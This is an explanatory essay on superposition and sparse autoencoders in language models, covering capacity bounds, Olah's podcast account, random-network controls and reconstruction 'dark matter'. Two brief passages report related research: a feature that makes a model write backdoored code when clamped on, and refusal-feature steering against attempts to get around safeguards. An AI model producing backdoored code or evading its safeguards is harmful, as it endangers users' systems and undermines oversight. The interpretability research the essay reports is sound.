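In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (February 2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng worked out how the number of features a network can store depends on how many are active at once. They asked how many dimensions a network needs to recover the strength of each of m features to within a fixed error, when any k or fewer of them may be active. The answer depends on how the network reads the features.

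| Method of reading | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any calculation, however complicated | on the order of k log(m/k) | not part of their result |
| One dot product per feature | on the order of k² log m | on the order of (k² / log k) log(m/k) |

The top row comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Its method finds the list of strengths with the smallest total among all those that could have produced the activation vector. This recovers the strengths exactly, but a network layer can't do this search in one step.

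Their proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses the random vectors described above. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, it is enough to keep every cosine below ε/k. The number of dimensions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed cosine, which explains the k² factor. For a million features and an error below 0.5, the formula guarantees that 12,288 dimensions can handle any seven active features. The same guarantee for 70 active features requires a hundred times as many dimensions.

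The other half of the proof shows that a cleverer choice of directions can't avoid most of this requirement. Alon's result implies that with too few dimensions, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. Garg and colleagues then use a theorem about networks of connected points to show that some feature must have at least 2k others interfering with it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so if those k are all active, the error exceeds the limit.

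Adding a bias and ReLU to the reading doesn't change this growth. If a ReLU output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the value before ReLU is already higher in those cases, so a cutoff on the dot product would work too. Removing ReLU eliminated superposition in the toy model because that network was trained to reduce its average error, and ReLU removes many small errors. Garg and colleagues instead require correct answers for every combination of features, including the worst one.

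Their result confirms the lesson's main claim. As long as k stays fixed, the number of features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even under the stricter requirement that the next layer can read each feature with a single dot product. The lesson leaves out k. If a space becomes ten times as large and k stays the same, the formula raises the number of features to the tenth power. If the network instead uses the larger space to have more features active at once, the number of active features grows only by a factor of about three.

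### Do the directions need to be nearly perpendicular?

Garg and colleagues also show that the lesson's requirement is stricter than necessary. A network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. The reading direction only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the network writes other features.

Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), which are only 37 degrees apart. If it reads "cat" by taking the dot product with (1, −4/3), it gets 1 from the "cat" direction and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 from the "happy" direction. If it reads "happy" with (0, 5/3), it gets 0 from "cat" and 1 from "happy". Both readings are exact, although neither the two writing directions nor the two reading directions are close to perpendicular.

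Garg and colleagues extend this to an exponential number of features by adding one shared vector to all the writing directions and a different one to all the reading directions. Any two features can then have writing directions with a cosine close to 1, but the vectors must be longer. If all the vectors have a length close to 1, each feature's writing and reading directions nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that approaches zero as the allowed error does.

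So a network could be in superposition without meeting the 85-degree condition, which matters to anyone checking the lesson by measuring angles in a real model. Luisto reports an average cosine of 0.27 between GPT-2's token vectors, for example, but each vector is probably a mixture of several features, so the average is weak evidence about the angles between the features themselves.

### Does this explain why larger models are better?

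Sanderson offers the link to model size only as a possibility, and it appears weak for a model as large as GPT-3. Reading each of 14 billion features with its own dot product would take about 170 trillion weights, nearly a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has, so the model would run out of parameters long before it ran out of directions.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions available may matter more in small models. The 8,000 directions that Luisto found in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, would cover only a small share of the people, places and phrases that a language model has to tell apart.

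Larger spaces also reduce interference, which seems a more plausible benefit. If the number of features stays the same, having ten times as many dimensions makes the typical cosine between random directions about a third as large. The forum post *how much superposition is there* estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with each other far less than 100,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. The random-vector formula supports this, giving a largest cosine of about 0.12 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, even though the first has 100 million times as many concepts. Less interference could let a model represent its features more accurately or keep more of them active at once. However, these calculations are about random vectors, and the lesson gives no evidence that trained models improve for this reason.

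The argument is harder to defend when it moves from the residual stream to the neurons. Sanderson and Sun suggest that a GPT-3 block might be "probing at" orders of magnitude more than 50,000 features, but the block takes only one dot product per neuron, or 49,152 for each vector. Garg and colleagues make the same point about layers in general. The next layer has only as many linear readings as it has neurons, however many features a vector stores. Combinations of neurons could still represent many more features, but the block would have to compute them from those 49,152 readings, so the counts of how many features a vector can store don't apply here.

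## Chris Olah on the Lex Fridman Podcast

Chris Olah relies on the same geometry as Sanderson, but he also states a condition that Sanderson leaves out, that few features are active at once. He appears at the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode of 11 November 2024, which runs more than five hours and is mostly an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Superposition comes up after four hours and forty minutes. The podcast's published text, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, often has "superstition" instead, so a search for "superposition" misses much of the explanation.

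### From word arithmetic to compressed sensing

Olah starts with the linear representation hypothesis, and his example is word arithmetic. If the vector for "king" is the sum of a direction for royalty and one for maleness, then

king − man + woman = (royal + male) − male + female = royal + female

which is roughly the vector for "queen". In the same way, "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy" gives something close to "pizza". What matters most to Olah is that a model can change one concept, such as gender, without disturbing another, such as royalty.

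Olah then points out that word vectors might have 500 entries, which leaves room for only 500 exactly perpendicular directions. He doubts that Italy is among the 500 most important concepts in English, since singular and plural, noun, verb and adjective would all come first, and there are many other countries. If a model has a direction for each of these concepts, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

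This is easier to picture than 12,288 dimensions, but the word arithmetic exposes a gap in the argument. If "pizza" is the sum of "Italy" and some kind of dish, it doesn't need its own direction, so 500 perpendicular directions could represent far more than 500 words. The argument applies only to concepts that a model can't build from others, and nobody knows how many there are.

Olah explains superposition using compressed sensing. Compressing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally loses information. But if the long list is mostly zeros, one can often recover it exactly.

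Suppose there are three concepts, Japan, Italy and royalty, and only two numbers to store them in. The first number is the strength of Japan plus the strength of royalty, and the second is the strength of Italy plus the strength of royalty.

| True strengths (Japan, Italy, royalty) | Stored numbers | Recovered strengths, assuming at most one concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
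| 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2 (wrong) |

The stored numbers 2 and 2 could come from royalty at strength 2, from Japan and Italy at 2 each, or from all three at 1. If at most one concept is present, only the first fits. The method fails in the last row because Japan and Italy are both present. Olah points out that people don't usually talk about both at the same time, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks exploit this.

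A network layer can't search through the possibilities like this. A neuron with weights of 1 and −1 detects Japan correctly at any strength. Italy gives it a negative value, which ReLU removes, and royalty gives it zero. No neuron can do this for royalty, because its value would have to rise when both stored numbers rise together but not when either rises alone. Toy networks avoid the problem by placing three directions 120 degrees apart, so that ReLU can remove every false signal. Olah doesn't mention ReLU in this part of the interview.

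Olah is more accurate than Bricken about capacity. He says that the number of concepts a network can fit depends on how sparse they are, and that the number of parameters probably sets an upper limit. He expects the network to reach this limit before it runs out of nearly perpendicular directions.

Olah also describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the network compresses its computation as well as its representations. The network we observe would be a compressed version of a much larger "upstairs model", where every neuron has one meaning and few connections. Training would in effect search through these large sparse networks for one that compresses well into the available space. Olah suggests this might explain why researchers who design sparse networks by hand have had little success, since ordinary training may already do this better. The idea is speculative. Toy networks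 can compute with features in superposition, but that doesn't show that a language model is a compressed version of some particular larger network.

### Features as the variables of a program

Olah had described this folding in a February 2023 lecture, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He compared his work to recovering the source code of a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the compiled file, its architecture to the processor, and a layer's activations to the program's state. A feature corresponds to a variable, and the weights define it from earlier features, just as code defines a variable from earlier ones. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights of a car detector make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

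Superposition makes the comparison less exact. A program normally gives each variable in use its own place in memory, but a network in superposition stores many variables in the same place and relies on most of them being zero.

In the lecture, Olah also explains why language models should have more superposition than vision models. A single photograph can contain many vertical edges, but he guesses that his own name comes up perhaps once in 100 million tokens. Language models also have many more concepts to represent, and the importance of those concepts falls off more slowly.

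When someone in the audience asked what a feature is, Olah said he had no compelling definition. Like the toy-models paper, he ruled out defining it by what humans can understand. He believes a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he didn't know how to make that precise.

In the podcast, Olah first introduces features as idealized neurons, or what "we would have liked the neurons to be". Fridman then suggests that a feature is a direction, and Olah replies, "Yeah, exactly." Podcast listeners therefore got a firmer definition than the lecture audience, although researchers had not settled what a feature is between the lecture and the podcast.

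Olah had also become more optimistic. In the lecture, he called superposition his "real fear" and said it was hard to study directly in real models. In the podcast, he said he had long thought his work might end by explaining why the problem was intractable, but that "a very natural simple technique", the sparse autoencoder, "just works".

### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Olah distinguishes the observation that some neurons are polysemantic from the hypothesis that superposition causes this. Superposition would also explain why even neurons that seem to respond to a single feature behave oddly when they are only slightly active. When a curve detector in InceptionV1 is at 5% of its maximum activation, it is often responding to something other than a curve, which may be noise or traces of other features.

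Lawrence Chan (2024) reports in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that many researchers and grantmakers conflate superposition with neuron polysemanticity. He doesn't dispute that neurons are often polysemantic. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. But Chan gives three ways besides superposition that neurons can become polysemantic.

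A network may have fewer features than neurons without lining them up with the neurons, as in the French-and-music example. Training may simply stop at a solution that is good enough, and mixing two rare features in one neuron seldom causes errors. The network may also merge features that tend to occur together. Or the task may call for mixing. Chan trained four neurons to multiply two numbers, which they can do approximately by using

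xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Each neuron then responds to a combination of x and y, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who expects one neuron per number, even though there are only two numbers to represent.

A network may also use nonlinear representations. When researchers scaled up the activations of one layer in InceptionV1 without changing their direction, the classifier's answer for one image changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". If the meaning depended only on direction, the answer should have stayed the same.

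Finally, a network might memorize answers without features in the usual sense. Mathematicians have designed networks that store facts in the binary digits of their weights and extract them one digit at a time. These designs need far more precise weights than real networks have, so Chan considers them the least realistic case.

He still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and he has no example of another cause from a real language model. The cause matters for choosing a method. If the features are perpendicular and there are fewer of them than dimensions, rotating the activation space is enough to give each one its own axis, but no rotation can do this under superposition. According to Chan, people often propose to solve superposition with older techniques that only work in the easier case.

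### Do sparse autoencoders validate superposition?

Olah's main evidence for superposition in real models is that sparse autoencoders work. They are the right tool if superposition is real, and researchers who tried them found readable features where they had found none before. Olah considers this "some non-trivial validation of linear representations and superposition".

Finding readable features is stronger evidence for the superposition hypothesis if they would be unlikely to appear were the hypothesis false. Suppose they would appear with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Finding them would then raise confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 90%. If the second probability were 0.8, confidence would rise only to 53%.

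Readable features don't require more features than dimensions, which is one reason to think the second probability is high. An autoencoder could recover the directions for French and music even though they don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same point about dictionary learning in general. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 neurons, and a dictionary of 512 entries was enough to find a feature for base64. Such results support linear representation more than they support superposition.

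### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A more direct test is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
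|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized except token vectors | trained | random |
| Fully randomized | random | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | new random noise each time a token appears | trained |

The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it. The team then gave the model pieces of text with certain tokens marked, and the model used the description to judge which marks were correct. A high score means the description fits the feature.

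The trained and random versions had similar scores at every model size, and both were far from the control. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in random and trained networks responded to different things. In random networks, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few, and this didn't change in later layers. Their printed examples from randomized models include features for "small", "tasks" and "Stark". In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions, while the random networks had almost no such features.

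Olah says in the interview that automatic labels are often true but too general, and the printed descriptions also show this problem. For example, the "Stark" feature's label was about people or things with authority over something.

### Why a random network has readable features

The structure of a random network's input remains recognizable in its output. Suppose an activation vector is Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same strengths but new directions, so an autoencoder can still find the structure.

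A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions has overlapping token directions before any training. The result from random networks therefore shows that an autoencoder can find such structure even if the model never learned it, but not that autoencoders find features where there is no superposition.

Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create some of this apparent sparsity. They passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and trained autoencoders on the output. The output was almost as easy to rebuild from a few directions as when the input was a sparse sum. This weakens the inference further, because an autoencoder may do well even when the input had no sparse features.

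*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares findings like these to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted social emotions.

### Replies and further tests

In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people replied that the scoring was at fault. Features that respond to one token are the easiest to describe, so a high average score is weak evidence about harder ones. One commenter had found a feature in a trained model that tracked a token's position in the text, and didn't expect to find a similar one in a random network.

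Commenters also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run this control in 2023. The team shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and again found many single-token features, but could make little sense of the other features. They also had evidence of a kind that random networks can't reproduce. The autoencoder is given only the activations, not what the rest of the model does with them, so if turning up an Arabic feature makes the model write Arabic, the explanation must lie in the model's later weights.

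Heap and colleagues largely agree with the replies. They argue that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra. Other measures do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a random GPT-2, but its features did not reappear when the autoencoder started from a different random seed.
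- *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how many input features each output feature depends on. These connections were always sparser in trained networks.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of three models, this search yielded one feature out of 600, and it was incoherent.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored close to unrestricted ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

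These directions were less random than they may seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in this model. When the team fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variation in the activations, down from 85%, and was clearly worse at editing facts. The learned directions matter, even if some of the usual scores barely reflect this.

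The same team also tested autoencoders on artificial data with superposition built in, using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variation. This is a hard test, since 20 active features typically produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45, ten times the figure for GPT-3's space. But it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

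Whether the method works "very, very well," as Olah claims, also depends on the measure. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The best evidence Olah mentions is a specific feature from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in May 2024, that responds to backdoors in computer code. When the researchers forced it on, the model wrote a backdoor. The images that activated it most showed ordinary-looking devices with hidden cameras. A random network would be unlikely to link those images to code, so the feature must reflect something the model learned. It is good evidence that the model represents an abstract concept linearly, but weaker evidence for superposition.

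### Working within a hypothesis that may be false

Superposition, as Olah explains it, depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which he accepts could be wrong. He says everything he has seen is consistent with the hypothesis, though he also counts features that need several dimensions as linear, which makes it harder to refute. He argues that scientists should still take a hypothesis seriously and pursue it as far as they can. His example, which he credits to his colleague Tom Henighan, is the caloric theory, the false theory that heat is a fluid that flows from hot objects to cold ones. Olah says that people who believed it developed the original combustion engines.

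This example has some historical support. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to show, correctly, that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. But he also assumed that an engine uses up no heat, when in fact it turns some of the heat into work. The theory was reliable for some questions and misleading for others, and people couldn't tell which were which from its successes.

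Olah also says it is very hard to design an experiment that disproves the caloric theory, but physicists did find evidence against it by testing where its predictions differed from its rival's. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which is hard to explain if the metal holds a limited amount of fluid. Running sparse autoencoders on random networks is a similar test, so a researcher can work within the hypothesis and still run such controls.

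Olah's defense also assumes that different groups pursue different hypotheses, so that society learns something even if most of the hypotheses fail. This works less well if every group pursues the same one. The person who started the forum thread guessed that half of mechanistic interpretability was work on sparse autoencoders. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls it "extremely wishful" to hope that whatever is nonlinear in a network happens not to matter.

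The risk depends on what researchers use the hypothesis for. To find a feature for backdoors and switch it on, they need only some features to be directions. In the lecture, Olah hopes to show that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation, by showing that it has no feature that would take part in doing it. This more ambitious argument requires a complete list of features, and it fails if the model represents anything important other than as a direction.

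## Welch Labs on sparse autoencoders and undiscovered features

The title of the Welch Labs video, *The Dark Matter of AI*, refers to how far researchers are from a complete list of a model's features. It comes from Olah's comparison between dark matter and the features that researchers believe a model has but have not yet extracted.

The 24-minute video is mainly about sparse autoencoders. It follows a prompt through the 26 layers of Gemma, a small open language model from Google. According to one viewer's time-stamped notes, it reaches polysemantic neurons at 6:10, superposition at 6:28 and sparse autoencoders at 6:56, and by 9:05 it has moved on to controlling a model with an extracted feature.

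The notes oversimplify the contrast between language models and vision models, whose neurons supposedly "cleanly detect faces or cars". As Chan points out in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, researchers were finding vision neurons that respond to unrelated concepts years before the superposition paper. The notes' weaker claim, that polysemantic neurons are more common in language models, fits what Olah said in his lecture.

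### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on another model's activation vectors. They run text through the language model, save the vectors from one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. The language model itself doesn't change. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

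h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder first turns the activation vector x into a list of strengths h, one for each feature in the dictionary. In the original design, σ is ReLU. The decoder then multiplies each column of W_dec by its feature's strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. The b's are adjustable constants. A sparse autoencoder expands a few dimensions into many features and then compresses them, the reverse of the toy model's order.

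Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) for French, (−1, 0) for music and (0.6, −0.8) for recipes. An autoencoder has found these directions and uses them for both encoding and decoding. Its biases are zero and λ is 0.1.

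| Text | x | Dot products (French, music, recipe) | After ReLU | Reconstruction | Error + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3, −1.8, −0.84 | 3, 0, 0 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 + 0.3 |
| Music at strength 2 | (−2, 0) | −1.2, 2, −1.2 | 0, 2, 0 | (−2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 |
| Both | (−0.2, 2.4) | 1.8, 0.2, −2.04 | 1.8, 0.2, 0 | (0.88, 1.44) | 2.09 + 0.2 |

The autoencoder works perfectly when one feature is present. When French and music are both present, they interfere, and it underestimates both.

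Without the penalty, training would not favor these three directions. A dictionary of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can also reconstruct every vector exactly, but none of its directions represents "French". It would need two features to describe the French text, with strengths of 1.8 and 2.4, giving a penalty of 0.42. The penalty with the French direction is only 0.3 because that direction describes the text with one feature.

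This works only if the features are sparse. On the text with both features, the four-direction dictionary has a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.29 for the dictionary of real features. If every text were either the French one or the mixed one, the dictionary of real features would have the lower average loss only when fewer than about one text in 18 was mixed. A better encoder would raise that limit, but extracting features depends on sparsity, as superposition does.

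The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If the autoencoder gives the French text a strength of s, the loss is (3 − s)² + 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 2.95 instead of 3. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the original design had difficulty detecting which features are present while estimating their strength.

The company therefore used a different function, JumpReLU, for Gemma Scope, its collection of over 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so a feature with a strength of 3 adds the same amount to the penalty as one with a strength of 2.95. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the original vectors.

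### How features get their labels

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lists test results for one of these autoencoders on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The autoencoder has 16,384 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Replacing the layer's activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions raises the language model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability.

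Neuronpedia scores this result 0.99 out of 1 because removing the layer's output entirely would raise the loss to 12.44. That baseline is very easy to beat, since guessing at random among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give about the same loss.

Training produces numbered features without names. *Making LLMs Explainable*, an article about Gemma Scope, describes how people label them. They pick a feature, see which tokens give it a high value, and look for what those tokens have in common. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, can do the same automatically. Neuronpedia shows that it labeled feature 164 of the autoencoder above "references to Wikipedia and its articles".

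These labels are guesses. For one feature in a larger Gemma model, Neuronpedia shows two labels from different language models. One reads "AIDS, DHCP, Chili, AJAX", and the other describes single-token acronyms and named entities. Neither has an accuracy score. Some features are hard to label. Among the 16 million features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison found one that seemed to combine God's approval, reports to the Admiralty, and patients telling doctors what they have been prescribed.

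A label can also fit a feature's examples even when the feature misses most instances of the concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity, how often the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, how often the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature that responds only to cooking blogs written in French is very specific to French but not very sensitive to it.

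People usually choose labels by looking at text that activates the feature, which doesn't measure sensitivity. To measure it, Anthropic had Claude rate how relevant each of several concepts was to each of 160,000 snippets of text. The features did not match their labels perfectly, and some evidence suggested that broad topics are spread over several features.

Introducing features this way leads to a different idea of what they are. Google DeepMind, on its *Gemma Scope* page, calls a feature "essentially a detector that lights up" when the model recognizes a concept, while Sanderson calls it a direction. A feature in a sparse autoencoder has both a detector, given by a row of W_enc, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, given by a column of W_dec, and training can make the two differ.

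Welch Labs shows viewers features that a tool extracted from a real model. This is more convincing evidence that models have features than Sanderson's explanation of how directions could store them, which includes no examples from a real model. But a list of labeled features can look more objective than it is, because researchers choose its length, and a longer list may split one feature into several, as Bricken explained.

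### Clamping a feature

Clamping a feature means fixing its strength at a chosen value, whatever the input. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a high value amplifies the feature and a low one dampens it. Google's PAIR research group explains that the decoder then turns the edited list of strengths back into an activation vector. The language model continues from that vector.

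In the example above, the French text has strengths of 3, 0 and 0. Clamping music to 5 changes them to 3, 5 and 0, and the decoder turns these into 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (−1, 0) = (−3.2, 2.4). If the model now starts writing about music, its later layers respond to that direction as the label predicts.

The label alone can't show this, because a feature could be active on every text about music without affecting what the model writes.

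A clamp can succeed even if the autoencoder hasn't found exactly the direction the model uses. For example, moving the vector by 5 along (−0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees from the music direction, would still raise the music reading by 4. Clamping would also work just as well if all the features were perpendicular, so a successful clamp doesn't confirm superposition.

Clamping can also have side effects. The dot product of the new vector with the French direction is 0.6 × (−3.2) + 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so adding music has cancelled the French signal. Directions in a real model overlap much less than these, but researchers often clamp features to very high values.

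*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features for refusing unsafe requests made a model better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. But it also worsened performance across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. This may be because amplifying the features interferes with other features, or because they represent more than refusal.

### Olah's analogy

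Olah suggested the analogy in July 2024, in the same *Circuits Updates*. His team had extracted 13 million features from Claude, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places. If each has its own feature, Claude has at least 1.3 billion features, and the team had found at most 1% of them.

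This is a rough estimate, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole collection like remarks at a lab meeting. Retellings sound more certain. The notes on the video describe features that researchers "know" exist, and *Strange Loops of Meaning* (2025), an essay on the same website, asserts that current techniques extract less than 1% of a model's concepts.

The estimate also assumes that each place needs its own feature, but a model might represent a coffee shop by combining features for its name, its street and coffee.

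If these rare features exist, an autoencoder would have trouble finding them. Learning a feature reduces the average loss by roughly its frequency times the square of its strength, so a limited dictionary fills with common features first. Engels and colleagues mention that Anthropic found this pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

A larger dictionary is harder to train. An autoencoder with 1.3 billion features for a model as wide as GPT-3 would need 32 trillion weights, more than 180 times as many as GPT-3. It would also need a huge amount of text, because a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears only about 100 times in 10 billion. Olah thinks it may be effectively impossible to extract the rarest features without a breakthrough. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tries specialized autoencoders for rare concepts.

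### What the autoencoders miss

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which they can measure. Undiscovered features should contribute to this error, and even rare ones could add up if there are many. If 1.3 billion features each occur once in 100 million tokens, a token has 13 of them on average. But the error could also contain noise, information that the model doesn't represent as a sparse sum of directions, and mistakes that the autoencoder introduces.

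To separate these, the team tested how much of the error a single matrix could predict from the activation vector. A matrix can predict a missing feature's contribution if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, because that contribution is the feature's reading multiplied by its direction. But it can't predict every mistake. In the table above, the error is zero for French alone and for music alone, so a matrix that gets both right must also predict zero when they occur together, when the actual error is (−1.08, 0.96).

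The team studied 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which autoencoders reconstruct more easily. That left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, with lower percentages for larger dictionaries. The team called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They compared the two in several ways, including training a new autoencoder on each.

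| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a larger dictionary, in middle layers | shrinks | stays about the same |
| Share that a new autoencoder left unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| How well descriptions fit the new features | about 5 percentage points better | about 5 percentage points worse |
| Effect on the model's predictions | roughly in proportion to its size | roughly in proportion to its size |

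The first row is the most important evidence against expecting larger autoencoders to explain everything. With the number of active features held at about 60, the nonlinear error stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes. If it consisted of undiscovered features, it should have shrunk as the dictionary grew. It did shrink somewhat in some other layers, so the pattern may not be general. Leaving out the nonlinear error also makes the model's predictions worse.

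The new autoencoders provide weaker evidence. The difference between 54% and 59% is small, and the autoencoder trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of that error. The nonlinear error may therefore contain fewer missing features than the linear error, but the experiment doesn't show that it contains none.

The interpretation of the two parts also depends on how realistic the team's model of activations is. They tested their method on artificial vectors built from features that an autoencoder had already found, with known amounts of noise added. Their estimates of the noise in the vectors and of the reconstruction errors correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method did not work as expected when they used random directions instead of those features. They suspect that random directions lack structure that real features have.

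The cause of the nonlinear error is also unclear. The team tried a slower, more careful calculation of feature strengths than the encoder's, which reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor estimates by the encoder are probably not the main cause. The autoencoder's directions may be slightly wrong, or the model may represent some information in a way that no sparse list of directions can capture.

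Larger autoencoders also tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. In his later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels suggests that autoencoders may systematically miss parts of activation space that contain dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs. Such features would be hard to find because they are common, not because they are rare like Olah's.

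None of this refutes Olah, who was estimating the number of undiscovered features, not their share of the error. Most of a model's features could be undiscovered even if much of the error has another cause. But viewers would expect too much of sparse autoencoders if they took the analogy to mean that everything unexplained is a feature that a bigger autoencoder could find.

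## What the explainers share and what learners took from them

Each of the six explanations leaves out some part of the original account, though not always the same part. In the table, "explained" means that a listener could afterwards describe what the ingredient does, and "mentioned" means that it comes up in less detail. The entries for The Inside View, the Dwarkesh Podcast, the lesson by Sanderson and Sun and the Lex Fridman Podcast come from transcripts. The Welch Labs entries come from a viewer's eight time-stamped notes, with a dash for anything the notes don't cover.

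| Ingredient | Nanda | Bricken and Douglas | 3Blue1Brown: one fact | 3Blue1Brown: geometry | Olah | Welch Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature as a direction | explained | mentioned | explained | explained | explained | – |
| Overlap | explained | mentioned | mentioned | explained | explained | – |
| Sparsity | explained | mentioned | absent | absent | explained | – |
| Nonlinear filtering | explained | absent | explained | absent | absent | – |
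| Interference cost | explained | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | – |
| Importance | absent | absent | absent | absent | mentioned | – |
| Computation as well as storage | explained | absent | explained | mentioned | explained | – |
| Definition of a feature | explained | explained | absent | absent | mentioned | – |
| Stated doubt | explained | explained | mentioned | mentioned | explained | mentioned |

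A few entries were hard to classify. Bricken defines sparsity and gives examples of rare things, but he never says why rare features can share neurons with little interference. Sanderson explains ReLU and an AND computation in the first part of his lesson, but no features share a neuron in that part. Nanda's transcript has "relevant output" in the sentence about removing false signals, where he almost certainly said "ReLU on the output".

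### Researchers and teachers

The three explanations by researchers all mention sparsity and interference. Sanderson never mentions sparsity, and he covers interference only by saying that a model might "tolerate some noise". However, he is the only one who follows a calculation from a layer's input to its output. His viewers learn what a layer does with a vector, but not why a vector full of overlapping features would still be readable.

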